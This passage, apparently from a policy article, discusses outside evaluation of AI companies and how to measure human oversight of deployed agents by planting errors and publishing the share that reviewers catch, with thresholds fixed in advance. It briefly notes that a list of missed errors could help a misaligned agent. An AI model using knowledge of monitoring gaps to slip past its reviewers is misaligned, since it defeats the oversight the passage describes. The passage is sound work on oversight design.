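Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Pistillo and colleagues don't think voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run. They want the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to develop a common standard, under which companies would report to the government, the public or both, and outsiders would check the reports.

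Some of the best indicators need less secrecy than METR's evidence did. Details of how a company speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same, but the share of planted errors its reviewers catch would help them little. A list of the missed errors could help an attacker or a misaligned agent, but assessors could keep the list private and still publish the share caught.

Organisations should also decide before a test what result would make them act. A benefits agency might announce that its agent will lose the power to suspend payments if staff catch fewer than 60 of 100 planted errors two quarters in a row. Staff who catch 70% of errors on average would almost never trigger this rule, while staff who catch 50% would trigger it about 94% of the time. The threshold of 60 is somewhat arbitrary, and people could reasonably argue for 50 or 80, but they should settle on a number before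 the test. Without a rule, an agency whose staff catch only 55 errors can decide that the errors were unfair and let the agent carry on.
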